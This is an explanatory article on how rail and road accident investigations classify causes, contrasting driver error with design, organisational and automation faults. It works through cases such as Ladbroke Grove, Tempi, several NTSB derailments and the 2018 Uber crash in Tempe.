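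Underlying factors can be far removed from the accident itself. RAIB investigated the deaths of two track workers struck by a train at Margam in Wales in 2019. In its annual report for 2020, RAIB (2021) listed safe work planning, monitoring and supervision, and safety leadership among the underlying factors, and suggested that the same weaknesses might exist across the industry. An American railroad filling in its return would have no obvious code for any of these factors.

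To find the causes, RAIB's investigators define the immediate cause, set out the sequence of events and draw a fault tree, according to RAIB's *Integration of a causal analysis process into an accident investigation organisation*. A fault tree starts with the accident at the top and branches down into the events and conditions that had to combine to produce it. *Causal Analysis*, Stewart's (2017) presentation of RAIB's approach, describes a simple two-part model. First, someone does something unsafe or fails to act, or a piece of equipment fails. Then the barriers that should have stopped the situation from getting worse also fail. If a driver was going too fast, an investigator using this model must also explain why nothing stopped the train.

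The industry's own investigators also look beyond the first mistake. Network Rail, which owns most of Britain's railway infrastructure, tells investigators in *A Guide to the 10 Incident Factors* (2013) that an individual's unsafe act is often the immediate cause, but that weaknesses in the system have usually made it more likely. Its form guidance, *Classification of Causes*, tells them to ask why the act occurred, why any unsafe conditions existed and what failed in supervision or management.

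Investigators who look for organisational problems tend to find them. The Health and Safety Laboratory reviewed 30 RAIB reports published between March and September 2007 for individual, job and organisational factors. Inadequate risk assessment by organisations was among the most common. Thirty reports from one year are a small sample, and RAIB's method almost guarantees that its reports will include organisational factors. Still, inadequate risk assessment is a specific problem that a railway can check for and correct.

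EU law defines its terms more exactly. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/572* (2020), which sets the structure of rail investigation reports, investigators use three terms:

- A causal factor is anything that would, if someone had corrected or avoided it, in all likelihood have prevented the accident. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Causal Factor* specifies that it can be an action, an omission, an event or a condition.
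- A contributing factor made the accident more likely, sooner or more severe, but the accident would have happened without it. This condition, which the European Union Agency for Railways' *Contributing Factor* also gives, is stricter than the everyday meaning of the term.
- A systemic factor is a causal or contributing factor that is organisational, managerial, societal or regulatory, and likely to affect similar events in future.

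The causal test is nearly the same as the one the Indiana researchers used for road accidents in the 1970s. Every systemic factor is also causal or contributing, so a badly run training programme can be both a systemic factor and a cause of the accident. The European Commission describes the three kinds as "equally important" in the annex to the regulation. The UK removed the regulation from its law in March 2024, but RAIB's reports still use broadly similar levels.

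### How a signal passed at danger is classified

When a train passes a red signal without permission, railway staff call it a "signal passed at danger", or SPAD. The term describes the event but not its cause. The driver may have missed the signal, the rails may have been too slippery for the brakes to work properly, or the signal may have been hard to see.

In Britain, the main type of signal passed at danger (SPAD) is Category A, which excludes cases where the signal changed to red too late for the driver to stop. Staff classify these events in two stages. RSSB's *Accident and Incident Investigation* (2012), then the industry's standard, had separate lists of event types for provisional and confirmed Category A SPADs, so staff could record an event quickly and reconsider its type once they knew more.

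Despite the neutral name, people still assumed that the driver was at fault. According to *Human Factors in Accident and Incident Investigation and Reporting* (2025), the public inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove collision recommended a review of the standard on SPADs to ensure "no presumption that driver error is the sole or principal cause". The inquiry also wanted to remove any presumption that the infrastructure could be only a contributory factor. This second point matters because investigators can mention a badly placed signal in a report and still understate its role by classifying it as contributory.

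Railroads in the United States have to choose a primary cause earlier, when they file the accident report. The Federal Railroad Administration's codes put failures to obey fixed, hand and radio signals in the human-factor group and problems with signalling equipment in a separate group. If both kinds of problem contributed, the railroad can use a second box to report the one it did not choose as primary.

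### Three trains that took curves too fast

The NTSB, which investigates major US rail accidents, states a probable cause, its formal finding on why the accident happened, and then lists contributing factors. It does not use the British or EU levels. Three derailments within about four years show how much its choice of probable cause can vary between physically similar accidents.

| | Spuyten Duyvil, New York | Philadelphia | DuPont, Washington |
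|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 December 2013 | 12 May 2015 | 18 December 2017 |
| Speed at the curve | 82 mph | 106 mph | 78 mph |
| Speed limit in the curve | 30 mph | 50 mph | 30 mph |
| Deaths | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| State of the engineer | Asleep | Distracted by another train's emergency | Lost track of the train's position |
| Main party in the probable cause | Engineer | Engineer | Sound Transit, the track's owner |

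Each train entered the curve at more than twice the limit. None had working positive train control, the American form of train protection, which would have slowed them automatically. In the United States, an "engineer" is the person who drives the train.

A Metro-North commuter train accelerated to 82 mph and derailed at Spuyten Duyvil, in the Bronx, without the engineer touching the brakes. He later described feeling "dazed" just before the derailment. According to the NTSB's *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* (2014), he had severe undiagnosed sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep. Less than two weeks before the accident, he had moved from late shifts to ones starting at four or five in the morning, which shifted his sleep by about twelve hours. Neither Metro-North nor the FRA required medical screening for sleep disorders.

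The NTSB gave the probable cause as the engineer's "noncompliance with the 30-mph speed restriction" because he had fallen asleep. It included his apnoea and shift change in the probable cause, and listed the lack of sleep screening and the missing train control as contributing factors. "Noncompliance" is an odd word for this, since he was not awake to obey the limit, but the finding is more informative than a code for speeding would be because it includes the apnoea and shift change.

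At Philadelphia, the engineer of an Amtrak train was awake and accelerating. He had heard radio reports that rocks had hit another train, and he was worried about its engineer and about people who might be on the track. The NTSB concluded that he probably lost track of where he was among the curves and believed he had reached a straight section. WHYY reported that Amtrak's engineers had to memorise the speed limits on their routes, and that there was no speed sign before the curve where the accident happened. Amtrak was a few months from finishing the installation of train control there.

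The NTSB's summary, *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 188*, gives the probable cause as "the engineer's acceleration to 106 mph as he entered a curve", due to his "loss of situational awareness". The board again listed the lack of train control as a contributing factor.

One of the four board members, Bella Dinh-Zarr, disagreed. She proposed naming the lack of train control as the probable cause and the engineer's distraction as a contributing cause, but lost the vote 3 to 1. The other side argued that the engineer alone is responsible for operating a train safely, and that train control is a backup in case the engineer fails, according to Wanek-Libman, in *NTSB*. The chairman, Christopher Hart, said "Primary to me is the human behavior", according to Billy Penn, a Philadelphia news site.

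The members who voted against Dinh-Zarr also thought train control mattered. Robert Sumwalt, who was in the majority, argued at the same meeting that if a single failure can lead to disaster, it sometimes will. The members disagreed about whether a missing safeguard can be the main cause of an accident when a person had the job of preventing it, and more evidence about the curve or the train could not have settled that question.

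At DuPont, Amtrak train 501 was making the first regular passenger run on a rebuilt line. The engineer had driven only one round trip on the line. He knew about the curve and planned to brake about a mile before it, but he missed the milepost and the signal he was looking for. He had seen no reason to look for the speed sign two miles before the curve, which was placed to suit freight trains with longer braking distances. Less than half a minute before the curve, an overspeed alarm went off. He did not recognise it, and he concentrated on the displays in the cab.

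NTSB's *Amtrak Passenger Train 501 Derailment* (2019) attributes the accident first to the "failure to provide an effective mitigation for the hazardous curve" by Sound Transit, the regional transit authority that owned the track. According to the finding, this allowed the engineer to enter the curve too fast, which he did because Amtrak had not trained him properly on the line or on the new locomotive. The state transportation department contributed by starting the service without being sure that the safety checks were complete.

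The evidence against Sound Transit was unusually direct. In April 2015, its staff had recorded the risk of a train derailing from excessive speed on the line's curves and rated it unacceptable. They lowered the rating because of several measures, including train control that Sound Transit would install later. The train control was delayed, but nobody changed the record, which still listed the hazard as "Completed Accepted" on the day of the accident. At the NTSB's hearing, board member Earl Weener, who had been to the scene at Spuyten Duyvil, asked managers from the organisations involved who had been responsible for dealing with the curve, and none of them answered.

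The two earlier accidents had also been warnings. The FRA had told passenger railroads to identify places where the speed limit dropped by 20 mph or more and to take precautions there. The resulting plans covered only lines already in use, so they did not include the DuPont curve. Two Amtrak supervisors noticed that the curve needed the same precautions but did not tell senior managers. Amtrak meant to update its plan in January, a few weeks after the service started.

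The findings therefore differ partly because the facts differed. At DuPont, the engineer was poorly prepared, the danger was on record and there had already been two similar derailments in the industry. But these facts do not fully explain why the board treated Philadelphia differently. Amtrak had received a general warning about excessive speed after Spuyten Duyvil, and it relied on its engineers' memory at a curve with no speed sign. If the board had begun with the owner of the track, it could have written a similar finding about Amtrak.

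New board members cannot be the whole explanation either, because Sumwalt signed the Spuyten Duyvil report, voted with the majority on Philadelphia and chaired the board for DuPont. In the DuPont case he said "The engineer was set up to fail", according to the Northwest News Network's *Deadly 2017 Amtrak Wreck Could Have Been Prevented, Feds Conclude*. Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg, in a statement attached to the DuPont report, called the engineer's failure "the final link in a very long chain of mismanagement events", almost the same terms NHTSA had used to describe its critical reason.

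Investigators using the EU definitions would have to call the lack of train control causal in each of the three accidents, alongside the engineer's actions. They could hardly call it a contributing factor, because the EU defines that as a factor whose removal would not have prevented the accident. The NTSB found that train control would have stopped the DuPont train before the curve, and its description of the system at Spuyten Duyvil implies the same there. WHYY reported that train control would have prevented the Philadelphia derailment.

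Counting the NTSB probable causes that start with the person driving gives two out of three. On the American return, all three accidents would probably have been classified under human factors, which includes headings for speed and for the physical condition of employees. An EU investigator would find both a human factor and a systemic factor in all three.

### What the percentages count

The human-factor share is based on a total that excludes accidents in which a train kills someone on the track but suffers little damage. Such accidents cause most deaths on the railway. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (2026) recorded 71 rail deaths in 2025. Of those killed, 53 were trespassers, 16 died in crossing accidents, and 2 (3 percent) belonged to neither group.

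The American figures show a similar pattern. The Howard Center for Investigative Journalism (2026) attributed more than 3,000 rail accidents and 23 deaths in a decade to human errors and track defects together. By comparison, FRA data in Operation Lifesaver's *Collisions & Casualties by Year* (2025) show 263 deaths in collisions at US level crossings in 2024 alone, and 2,027 from 2017 to 2024. Figures available by early December showed another 216 deaths in 2025. These totals exclude trespassers, whose deaths per train-mile have nearly doubled since 2015, according to Legis1's summary of a Congressional Research Service report.

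The Howard Center's 23 deaths average between two and three a year. Without them, the annual number of deaths on American railways would have been almost the same.

Some people who die on the track are neither trespassers nor crossing users. RAIB's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) mentions two British accidents in which people fell onto the track and trains killed them some time later. In the accident at Stratford, on the London Underground, RAIB also looked at the chance to stop the train after the fall, and raised the question of how attentive the operators of automatic trains are.

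The share of all railway deaths due to human error depends mainly on whose errors are counted. Most trespassers and many motorists at crossings did something they should not have done, so including them would give a very high percentage, perhaps as high as the one for roads, while counting only the errors of railway staff would give a much lower one. The American figure of 37 percent is a share of damaging train accidents, not of deaths, so a derailment that hurts nobody counts as much as the one at Philadelphia.

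## How can a finding of driver error hide a design fault?

A correct finding of driver error can leave a design fault undiscovered, because investigators who have found an error may look no further. In his slides *Crash Causation Studies* (2019), Ezra Hauer, a road safety researcher at the University of Toronto, discusses an example from the American study of large trucks in which a tow truck hit an SUV that was turning left at a traffic light. The critical reason was that the driver "failed to look or looked but did not see", and the example lists no vehicle or road factors.

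Hauer asks why not. At some junctions, drivers turning left must find their own gap in the oncoming traffic, while at others a separate signal phase holds that traffic at red as they turn. If this junction had no such phase, adding one would probably have prevented the crash. But a junction without one breaks no rule, so researchers looking for defects have nothing to record.

### Where the search stops

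Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described in a 1990 article how investigators work backwards from an accident. Every event follows from earlier ones, so they could go on forever, but they stop when they reach a cause that looks familiar and that they know how to correct. A driver's mistake usually meets both conditions, since everyone makes mistakes and an employer can always order more training. In an essay on whether human error is a useful concept for designing safe systems, Rasmussen complained that investigators typically settle on an error by someone directly involved, such as a pilot or train driver, and that organisations then put great effort into training and safety campaigns.

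For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Jonas Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden and found that many investigations ended at causes that already had a practical remedy. Stopping there is a sensible way to spend a limited budget on one accident, but it becomes a problem when someone adds up the results of thousands of investigations to explain why accidents happen.

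A study's definition of a cause can also end the search early. The Indiana researchers counted only things without which the accident would not have happened. According to UTTRI, the University of Toronto's transport research institute, Hauer argues that almost nothing from the minutes before a crash passes this test, whereas what a driver did in the last seconds nearly always does. In *Crash causation and prevention* (2020), he therefore calls the dominance of the road user a "quasi-finding". (He overstates the point a little, since the Indiana team also found many environmental causes.)

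Hauer would count as a cause any circumstance or action that changes how likely or how severe such crashes are. By this definition, the missing turn phase is a cause, even though most drivers turn safely without it. The drawback is that nobody can apply the definition by examining a single crash, so researchers have to compare many junctions with and without the turn phase.

### Hindsight

Investigators know how the journey ended, and this changes how they see the decisions that came before. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read the same passage about a war between British and Gurkha forces in 1814 and estimated how likely each outcome had been. Those who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent.

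People also judge the same decision more harshly if it turned out badly, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Robert Caplan and colleagues, in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), asked 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of "appropriate" ratings fell by 31 percentage points.

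Neither experiment involved transport, and crash investigators have evidence such as skid marks and data recorders, so they don't rely on opinion alone. But the anaesthetists were experts judging their own field, so expertise doesn't seem to do much to stop people from judging an action by its outcome. A driver who glances at a mirror for a second may have done the same thing safely a thousand times, and the glance looks careless only because a crash followed.

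Hindsight can also make a designer or manager look careless. Kim Kamin and Jeffrey Rachlinski, in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), asked some participants whether a city should pay for a precaution against floods, and 24 percent thought it should. Other participants were told that the city had decided against the precaution and a flood had followed, and 57 percent of them found the city negligent. An investigator who moves from blaming the driver to blaming the railway is still subject to hindsight bias. Written warnings from before the accident are better evidence against an organisation, because they show what someone knew.

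### Faults that wait for an error

The British psychologist James Reason distinguished active failures, which people at the scene commit just before an accident, from latent conditions, which designers, managers and rule-makers create, sometimes years earlier. A latent condition may do no harm until an active failure coincides with it. Examples include a signal that drivers find hard to see and a training course that leaves out the difficult part of a route. Reason pictured a system's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up.

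Latent conditions are easy to miss because they are also present on every day without an accident. A driver's lapse explains why a crash happened on a particular day, whereas a badly marked junction that drivers have used for ten years does not seem to. But the junction may explain why so many lapses there end in a crash.

Some latent conditions also encourage the error itself. In *The Human Contribution*, Reason compares routine rule-breaking to the muddy tracks people make across the grass in a park because they are shorter than the planned paths. People break rules this way when procedures are clumsy and the workplace rarely punishes violations or rewards compliance. After an accident, an investigator can truthfully write that a worker broke the rule, although most of the worker's colleagues may break it too.

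### Manuals, courts and employers

Investigators' findings also depend on the instructions they follow. Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel examined eight accident investigation manuals in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009). Every manual treated an accident as a branching chain of events, and most of the guidance directed investigators to factors involving people, technology, organisation and information. They concluded that the causes found in an investigation reflect the accident model behind it. They studied only the manuals, so their work is weaker evidence of how much the choice of manual changes the findings in practice.

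A much older comparison comes closer to showing that. David Shinar, a psychologist who had worked on the Indiana study, mentions it in *Crash Causation, Countermeasures, and Policy Implications* (2019), a set of slides. In 1937, police attributed 99 percent of 148 crashes in Oxfordshire to human causes, while an engineering assessment found road defects in 76 percent. Someone relying only on the police figure would plan very different repairs from someone relying only on the engineers'.

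Shinar also lists six studies from 1975 to 2016 that put the human share of crash causes between 88 and 99 percent, and asks whether the consistency comes from the crashes or from "our mindset". In the journal article *Crash causes, countermeasures, and safety policy implications* (2019), he attributes the figure of about 90 percent to "threshold bias", meaning researchers hold drivers to a stricter standard than cars and roads.

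Anders Lie and Claes Tingvall, two Swedish road safety researchers, argue in *Are crash causation studies the best way to understand system failures* (2024) that the legal framework supports a focus on the driver because it is designed to find a main cause and a suspect. A prosecutor can charge a driver much more easily than a highway department whose accumulated decisions contributed to a crash. Companies also have an incentive to blame the driver, since retraining a driver usually costs less than rebuilding a line or recalling a fleet. It's hard to prove that this incentive changed a particular finding, but it is a good reason not to let a company investigate itself.

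Punishing drivers for errors can also suppress the evidence that would reveal a design fault. Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who rejects human error as an explanation for accidents, argues that staff who fear punishment stop reporting safety problems. If Dekker is right, a railway that disciplines every driver who misreads a particular signal will receive fewer reports of misreadings, and may conclude that the signal is safe.

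### A different question

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control in *Engineering a Safer World*. Her method begins with a condition that must always hold, such as "two trains must never approach each other on the same track". The investigator then draws a diagram of everyone who helps maintain that condition, from the signaller to the regulator, showing the instructions each gives and the information each gets back. For each person, the investigator asks what they were responsible for, what they believed at the time, and why their action seemed reasonable to them.

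Leveson looks for why the controls did not keep the system safe, whereas an ordinary investigation looks for the event that went wrong. There may be no single broken part. A signaller who follows the rules, a manager who stays within budget and a contractor who finishes on schedule can together remove the last protection against a mistake. Under her method, the investigator must explain the driver's action as well as record it.

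### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a commuter train leaving London's Paddington station passed signal SN109 at red and ran into an express. The collision killed 31 people, including both drivers. The commuter train's driver had qualified 13 days earlier.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded in 2001 that the driver had probably believed he had a signal to proceed. Overhead equipment obstructed the view of the signal, its lights had an unusual layout, and the sun was low and bright that morning. The train had a warning device, but it sounded the same horn for yellow and red signals, and a driver could cancel it and carry on.

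Trains had already passed SN109 at danger eight times since 1993. Some of these events will happen by chance at a busy signal, but eight in about six years is hard to explain by bad driving alone, unless the least careful drivers were concentrated at that signal. Railtrack, which owned the infrastructure, had repeatedly failed to convene the committee of specialists that should have checked how well drivers could see the signal.

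Each of those earlier events could have been recorded, perhaps correctly, as a driver's mistake, and the pattern would have been visible only to someone who sorted the records by signal. The warnings came before the collision, so this criticism of Railtrack does not depend much on hindsight. Such a case gives particular support to the inquiry's demand that nobody presume driver error is the main cause when a train passes a signal at danger.

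### Santiago de Compostela

On 24 July 2013, a Spanish express train reached a curve outside Santiago de Compostela at 179 km/h, where the limit was 80 km/h. The train derailed and 79 people died, according to the trial court. The driver had been on the phone to the train's conductor about a later stop and had lost track of where he was.

The equipment did not correct his mistake. The more advanced European train control system did not cover the curve, and the older system in use there did not enforce the 80 km/h limit. A senior driver at Renfe, the train operator, had warned in writing about the curve in 2011. Soon after the derailment, the infrastructure manager, Adif, installed track beacons that would brake a speeding train before the curve, so a remedy had been available without the advanced system.

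In its 2014 report, Spain's rail accident commission attributed the derailment to the driver's speed and inattention. The EU rail agency reviewed the investigation in 2016 and found that it was not independent, because the team included people from Renfe and Adif, and that the report concentrated on the driver's error without properly examining the underlying causes. Even if the commission was right about the driver, an accurate account of the last few minutes before the derailment could leave out the decision to rely on his memory.

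In July 2024, a judge in Santiago convicted both the driver and Adif's former head of traffic safety of homicide by serious negligence and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. She held the safety manager responsible for failing to deal with the risk at the curve. The case then went on appeal to the provincial court in A Coruña, so her division of responsibility may not be final.

### Tempi

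On 28 February 2023, a passenger train and a freight train collided head-on near Tempi in Greece, killing 57 people. The next day, Prime Minister Kyriakos Mitsotakis said the disaster was mainly due to "tragic human error". The station master at Larissa admitted a share of responsibility, as Reuters reported in *At least 57 killed in Greece's worst train disaster* (2023). Within a week, Mitsotakis apologised and wrote that the government must not hide behind human error.

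In its report *Head-on collision between a passenger train and a freight train in Tempi* (2025), the Greek accident investigation body, EODASAAM, confirmed the station master's mistake. He could have set the passenger train's route automatically, which would have positioned every switch correctly. Instead, he operated the switches one by one and forgot a pair, which sent the train onto the track the freight train was using. The passenger train left at 23:05 and the trains collided shortly after 23:18, so nobody corrected the mistake for about 13 minutes.

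Leveson's questions apply well to this accident. The station master needed reliable information about the switches, but it was spread over several places on the control panel, and he had no clear written instructions. Equipment failures had added to his work. The equipment was placed so that he could not watch the traffic while holding a conversation, and he had an unprecedented number of conversations that night. He was also preoccupied with correcting an earlier error involving another train.

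The passenger train's drivers could also have caught the mistake. They did not repeat the station master's order back to him, and he did not correct this. When the switches sent them onto the opposite track, they had little reason for alarm, because the same thing had happened to them earlier that day on the way to Larissa. EODASAAM found no sign that the infrastructure manager had any arrangement for lowering the speed limit when the signalling was in poor condition. The trains were travelling at about 150 and 90 km/h, both within the limits.

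The investigators also found that blaming front-line staff had concealed problems before. Greece had no functioning independent body to investigate rail accidents at the time, so lessons from earlier accidents depended on the companies' own inquiries. Those inquiries focused on individual errors and, according to EODASAAM, were too shallow to bring about lasting changes. Accou (2025) adds in *Learning from the Tempi accident*, a presentation for the EU rail agency, that the agency had itself identified relevant problems but that the necessary improvements came too slowly.

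The criminal trial opened in Larissa on 23 March 2026, and Newsday (2026) reported that it was likely to last two years. By the 51st hearing, on 23 November, the court had dealt with 183 of the 366 listed witnesses, including some it no longer needed to hear (Newpost.gr, *Τέμπη*, 2026). The 36 defendants include station masters. Victims' relatives have objected that the train operator's executives face only misdemeanour charges (Katsaros, *Δίκη για τα Τέμπη*, 2026).

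On 3 December, a station master from Neoi Poroi, the station at the other end of the section, testified in the Tempi trial that automatic route-setting would have prevented the mistake, according to Skai.gr's *Σταθμάρχης Νέων Πόρων στη δίκη για τα Τέμπη* (2026). This agrees with the investigators. A prosecutor can argue from it that the defendant ignored a safer method, while a defence lawyer can argue that a safe railway would not have let an inexperienced man choose the less safe method on a difficult night.

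### Changing the road and keeping the drivers

Investigators can argue indefinitely about whether a junction contributed to a particular crash. A more useful test is to rebuild the junction and see whether the same population of drivers has fewer crashes.

In *Crash and Injury Reduction Following Installation of Roundabouts in the United States* (2001), Richard Retting and colleagues studied 24 junctions where roundabouts had replaced stop signs or traffic lights. Crashes fell by 38 percent and crashes with injuries by 76 percent. The researchers estimated that fatal and incapacitating crashes fell by about 90 percent, but that figure is less certain because such crashes are rare at any one junction. Rune Elvik's review of studies from several countries, *Road safety effects of roundabouts* (2017), found smaller reductions of about 40 percent for injury crashes and 65 percent for fatal ones.

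Engineers tend to rebuild a junction after an unusually bad year, so some of the fall in crashes afterwards may be due to chance. If a junction averages four crashes a year and happens to have eight, the number will probably fall the next year even if nobody changes anything. Retting and colleagues allowed for this with a method that Hauer did much to develop. It combines a junction's own record with the records of similar junctions to estimate how many crashes there would have been without the change.

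If a junction had 100 crashes, 30 of them with injuries, the first two American percentages imply that it would have about 62 after conversion, 7 of them with injuries. Crashes without injuries would fall only from 70 to 55, so drivers would still be making mistakes, but at lower speeds and shallower angles, and far fewer people would get hurt.

Changes to whole streets can have a similar effect. Chris Grundy and colleagues estimated in *Effect of 20 mph traffic speed zones on road injuries in London* (2009) that 20 mph zones reduced casualties by 42 percent, after allowing for the general downward trend. The zones used humps and other physical measures, so they did not depend on drivers remembering the limit. Casualties also fell slightly in neighbouring areas, which makes it unlikely that the danger had moved there.

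Redesigning a junction can also make it more dangerous for some road users. Stijn Daniels and colleagues, in *Effects of roundabouts on traffic safety for bicyclists* (2008), studied 91 roundabouts in Flanders and found that injury crashes involving cyclists rose by 27 percent after the junctions were converted. An investigator of one of these crashes might still write that a driver had failed to give way, although the new layout had made such crashes more common.

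These results support the fairly strong conclusion that many of the crashes investigators attribute to drivers also depend on the road, even where the road meets every standard. But they depend on the driver too, so either a roundabout or a slower driver might have prevented the same crash. Speed cameras change drivers' behaviour without changing the road, and a 2010 Cochrane review found reductions of 11 to 44 percent in fatal and serious crashes near them.

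### What drivers contribute

The best evidence that design does not explain every crash comes from studies that compare drivers who crashed with drivers who did not. These studies avoid much of the hindsight problem because researchers measure the same behaviour in both groups. In *Drug and Alcohol Crash Risk* (2015), Richard Compton and Amy Berning of NHTSA compared drivers who crashed in Virginia Beach with other drivers at the same place, day of the week and time. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent, the legal limit in most American states, were about four times as likely to crash as sober drivers, and those at 0.15 percent were about twelve times as likely. The roads cannot explain the difference, because both groups used the same ones.

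Shinar explains the odds ratio, a common measure for such comparisons. If, for example, 10 of 100 drivers in crashes were holding a phone, and drivers were holding one in 30 of 1,000 ordinary moments of driving, the odds would be 10/90 in the crashes and 30/970 in ordinary driving. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.6. Thomas Dingus and colleagues (2016), who had video from inside the cars of more than 3,500 American drivers, found the same odds ratio for using a hand-held phone.

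Speed also strongly affects crash risk. The textbook *The Transport System and Transport Policy* (2023) describes the relation for an individual vehicle as exponential, which means that each extra 10 km/h multiplies the risk by the same amount. If an extra 10 km/h raised the risk by half, an extra 20 km/h would raise it to 2.25 times the original level.

Alcohol, phones and speeding are real causes of crashes, not just labels that investigators apply afterwards. But they don't account for all of the roughly 90 percent of crashes attributed to driver error, many of which involve sober drivers who misjudged a gap or failed to notice a cyclist.

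### Is "human error" a useful category?

Dekker rejects human error as an explanation for accidents. In *The Field Guide*, he calls the habit of removing unreliable individuals the "bad apple theory" and argues that an accident has no root or primary cause. He sees an error as a symptom of trouble deeper in the system and thinks an investigation should start with the error rather than end once it is found.

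Research that traces errors to causes in the organisation doesn't imply that individuals bear no responsibility, though critics can fairly object that some slogans do. The Safe System principles that Shinar presents require individuals to act with care and obey the law, and make the regulator share responsibility for preventing injuries. The judge at Santiago convicted both the driver and a manager.

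A more serious complaint is that organisational explanations are hard to test. Any large railway has gaps in its training and maintenance, so an investigator who looks for them after an accident will find some. Reason himself asked in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997) whether investigators had come to put too much weight on remote causes, which are often present in organisations that have no accident. EODASAAM listed the Greek economic crisis among the underlying factors at Tempi. The crisis may well have made accidents more likely across the network, but it can't explain why one station master forgot one pair of switches. The layout of his control panel is a better explanation, and a railway could test it by comparing how often other station masters make the same mistake on that panel and on a different one.

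Reiman and Rollenhagen, two Nordic safety researchers, observe that people have sometimes explained a major accident in hindsight to fit the safety theory it had seemed to disprove. Someone who always finds a management failure is as much at risk of doing this as someone who always finds a careless driver.

The dispute is partly about how much the category "human error" should cover. A blood test can establish that a driver was drunk, and researchers can also measure drinking among drivers who don't crash. "Failed to look properly" is a judgement that investigators normally make only after a collision. Counting both as "human error" makes that judgement seem as reliable as a blood test. It also groups together crashes that may need different remedies, since breath testing might prevent a drunk-driving crash, while a separate signal for turning traffic might prevent one blamed on a failure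 to look.

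## Who is recorded as being at fault when a driver supervises automation?

With driver assistance, a driver can make a new kind of error by failing to notice in time that the car is about to do something wrong. If the software in a Level 2 car doesn't detect a stopped truck and the supervising driver doesn't notice it either, only the driver's failure fits the usual categories of driver error, such as distraction or failing to look.

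### Watching for rare failures

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), decades before such cars existed. Writing mainly about industrial plants, she observed that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. Those tasks usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge called monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible" because even highly motivated people lose concentration after about half an hour of watching a display on which very little happens.

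She took the half-hour limit from Norman Mackworth, whose volunteers watched a pointer step round a blank dial and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that. They still caught most of them, so "impossible" is too strong, but a driver who missed a quarter of software failures would be a poor safeguard.

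Bainbridge pointed out the further difficulty that operators lose manual skills they don't use, yet usually have to take over when something unusual is happening, which calls for more skill than normal.

Better software can also make the driver a worse supervisor. People are worse at detecting failures in a system that seldom fails, according to research cited in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), its report on a death in Tempe, Arizona. If software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver misses one mistake in ten, the car will crash about once every 10,000 miles. If engineers make the software ten times as reliable, but the driver relaxes and misses half of the mistakes, the car will crash about once every 20,000 miles. The tenfold improvement in the software has then only halved the crash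 rate, and all the remaining crashes involve an inattentive driver.

Even a driver who gets a warning needs time to respond. In a 2017 simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took back control at 70 mph after a prompt. The median time was about 4.5 seconds for drivers doing nothing else and about 6 seconds for those who had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 140 metres in 4.5 seconds. These drivers faced no danger and could take their time, so people would probably react faster in an emergency. But they got a prompt, whereas a driver supervising a Level 2 car may have to notice the danger unaided.

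### The death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with an experimental system that Uber intended to work at Level 4. During tests, however, an operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, a task much like that of a driver in a Level 2 car.

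The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator, Rafaela Vasquez:

| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
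| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the operator takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators reported that they occasionally met such pedestrians.

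Uber had programmed the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms causing sudden braking. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer prevent this one, so the system planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, to avoid possible interference between Volvo's radar and its own. Volvo's simulations suggested that its standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. When Uber resumed testing that December, it changed the frequency of its radars and left Volvo's system on.

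Vasquez's inattention was also a cause. The NTSB found that she had streamed a video on her phone throughout and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds. An attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking hard within 1.9 seconds of leaving the curve before the crash site. That 1.9 seconds is less than half the median takeover time in the simulator study, but a driver already watching the road would have reacted faster.

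The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because of her phone. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its lack of measures against their growing complacency, Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Neither the probable cause nor the contributing factors include the software's failure to recognise a pedestrian. The board discusses that failure at length elsewhere in the report, but a database that copied only the probable cause would record a distracted driver and no software fault.

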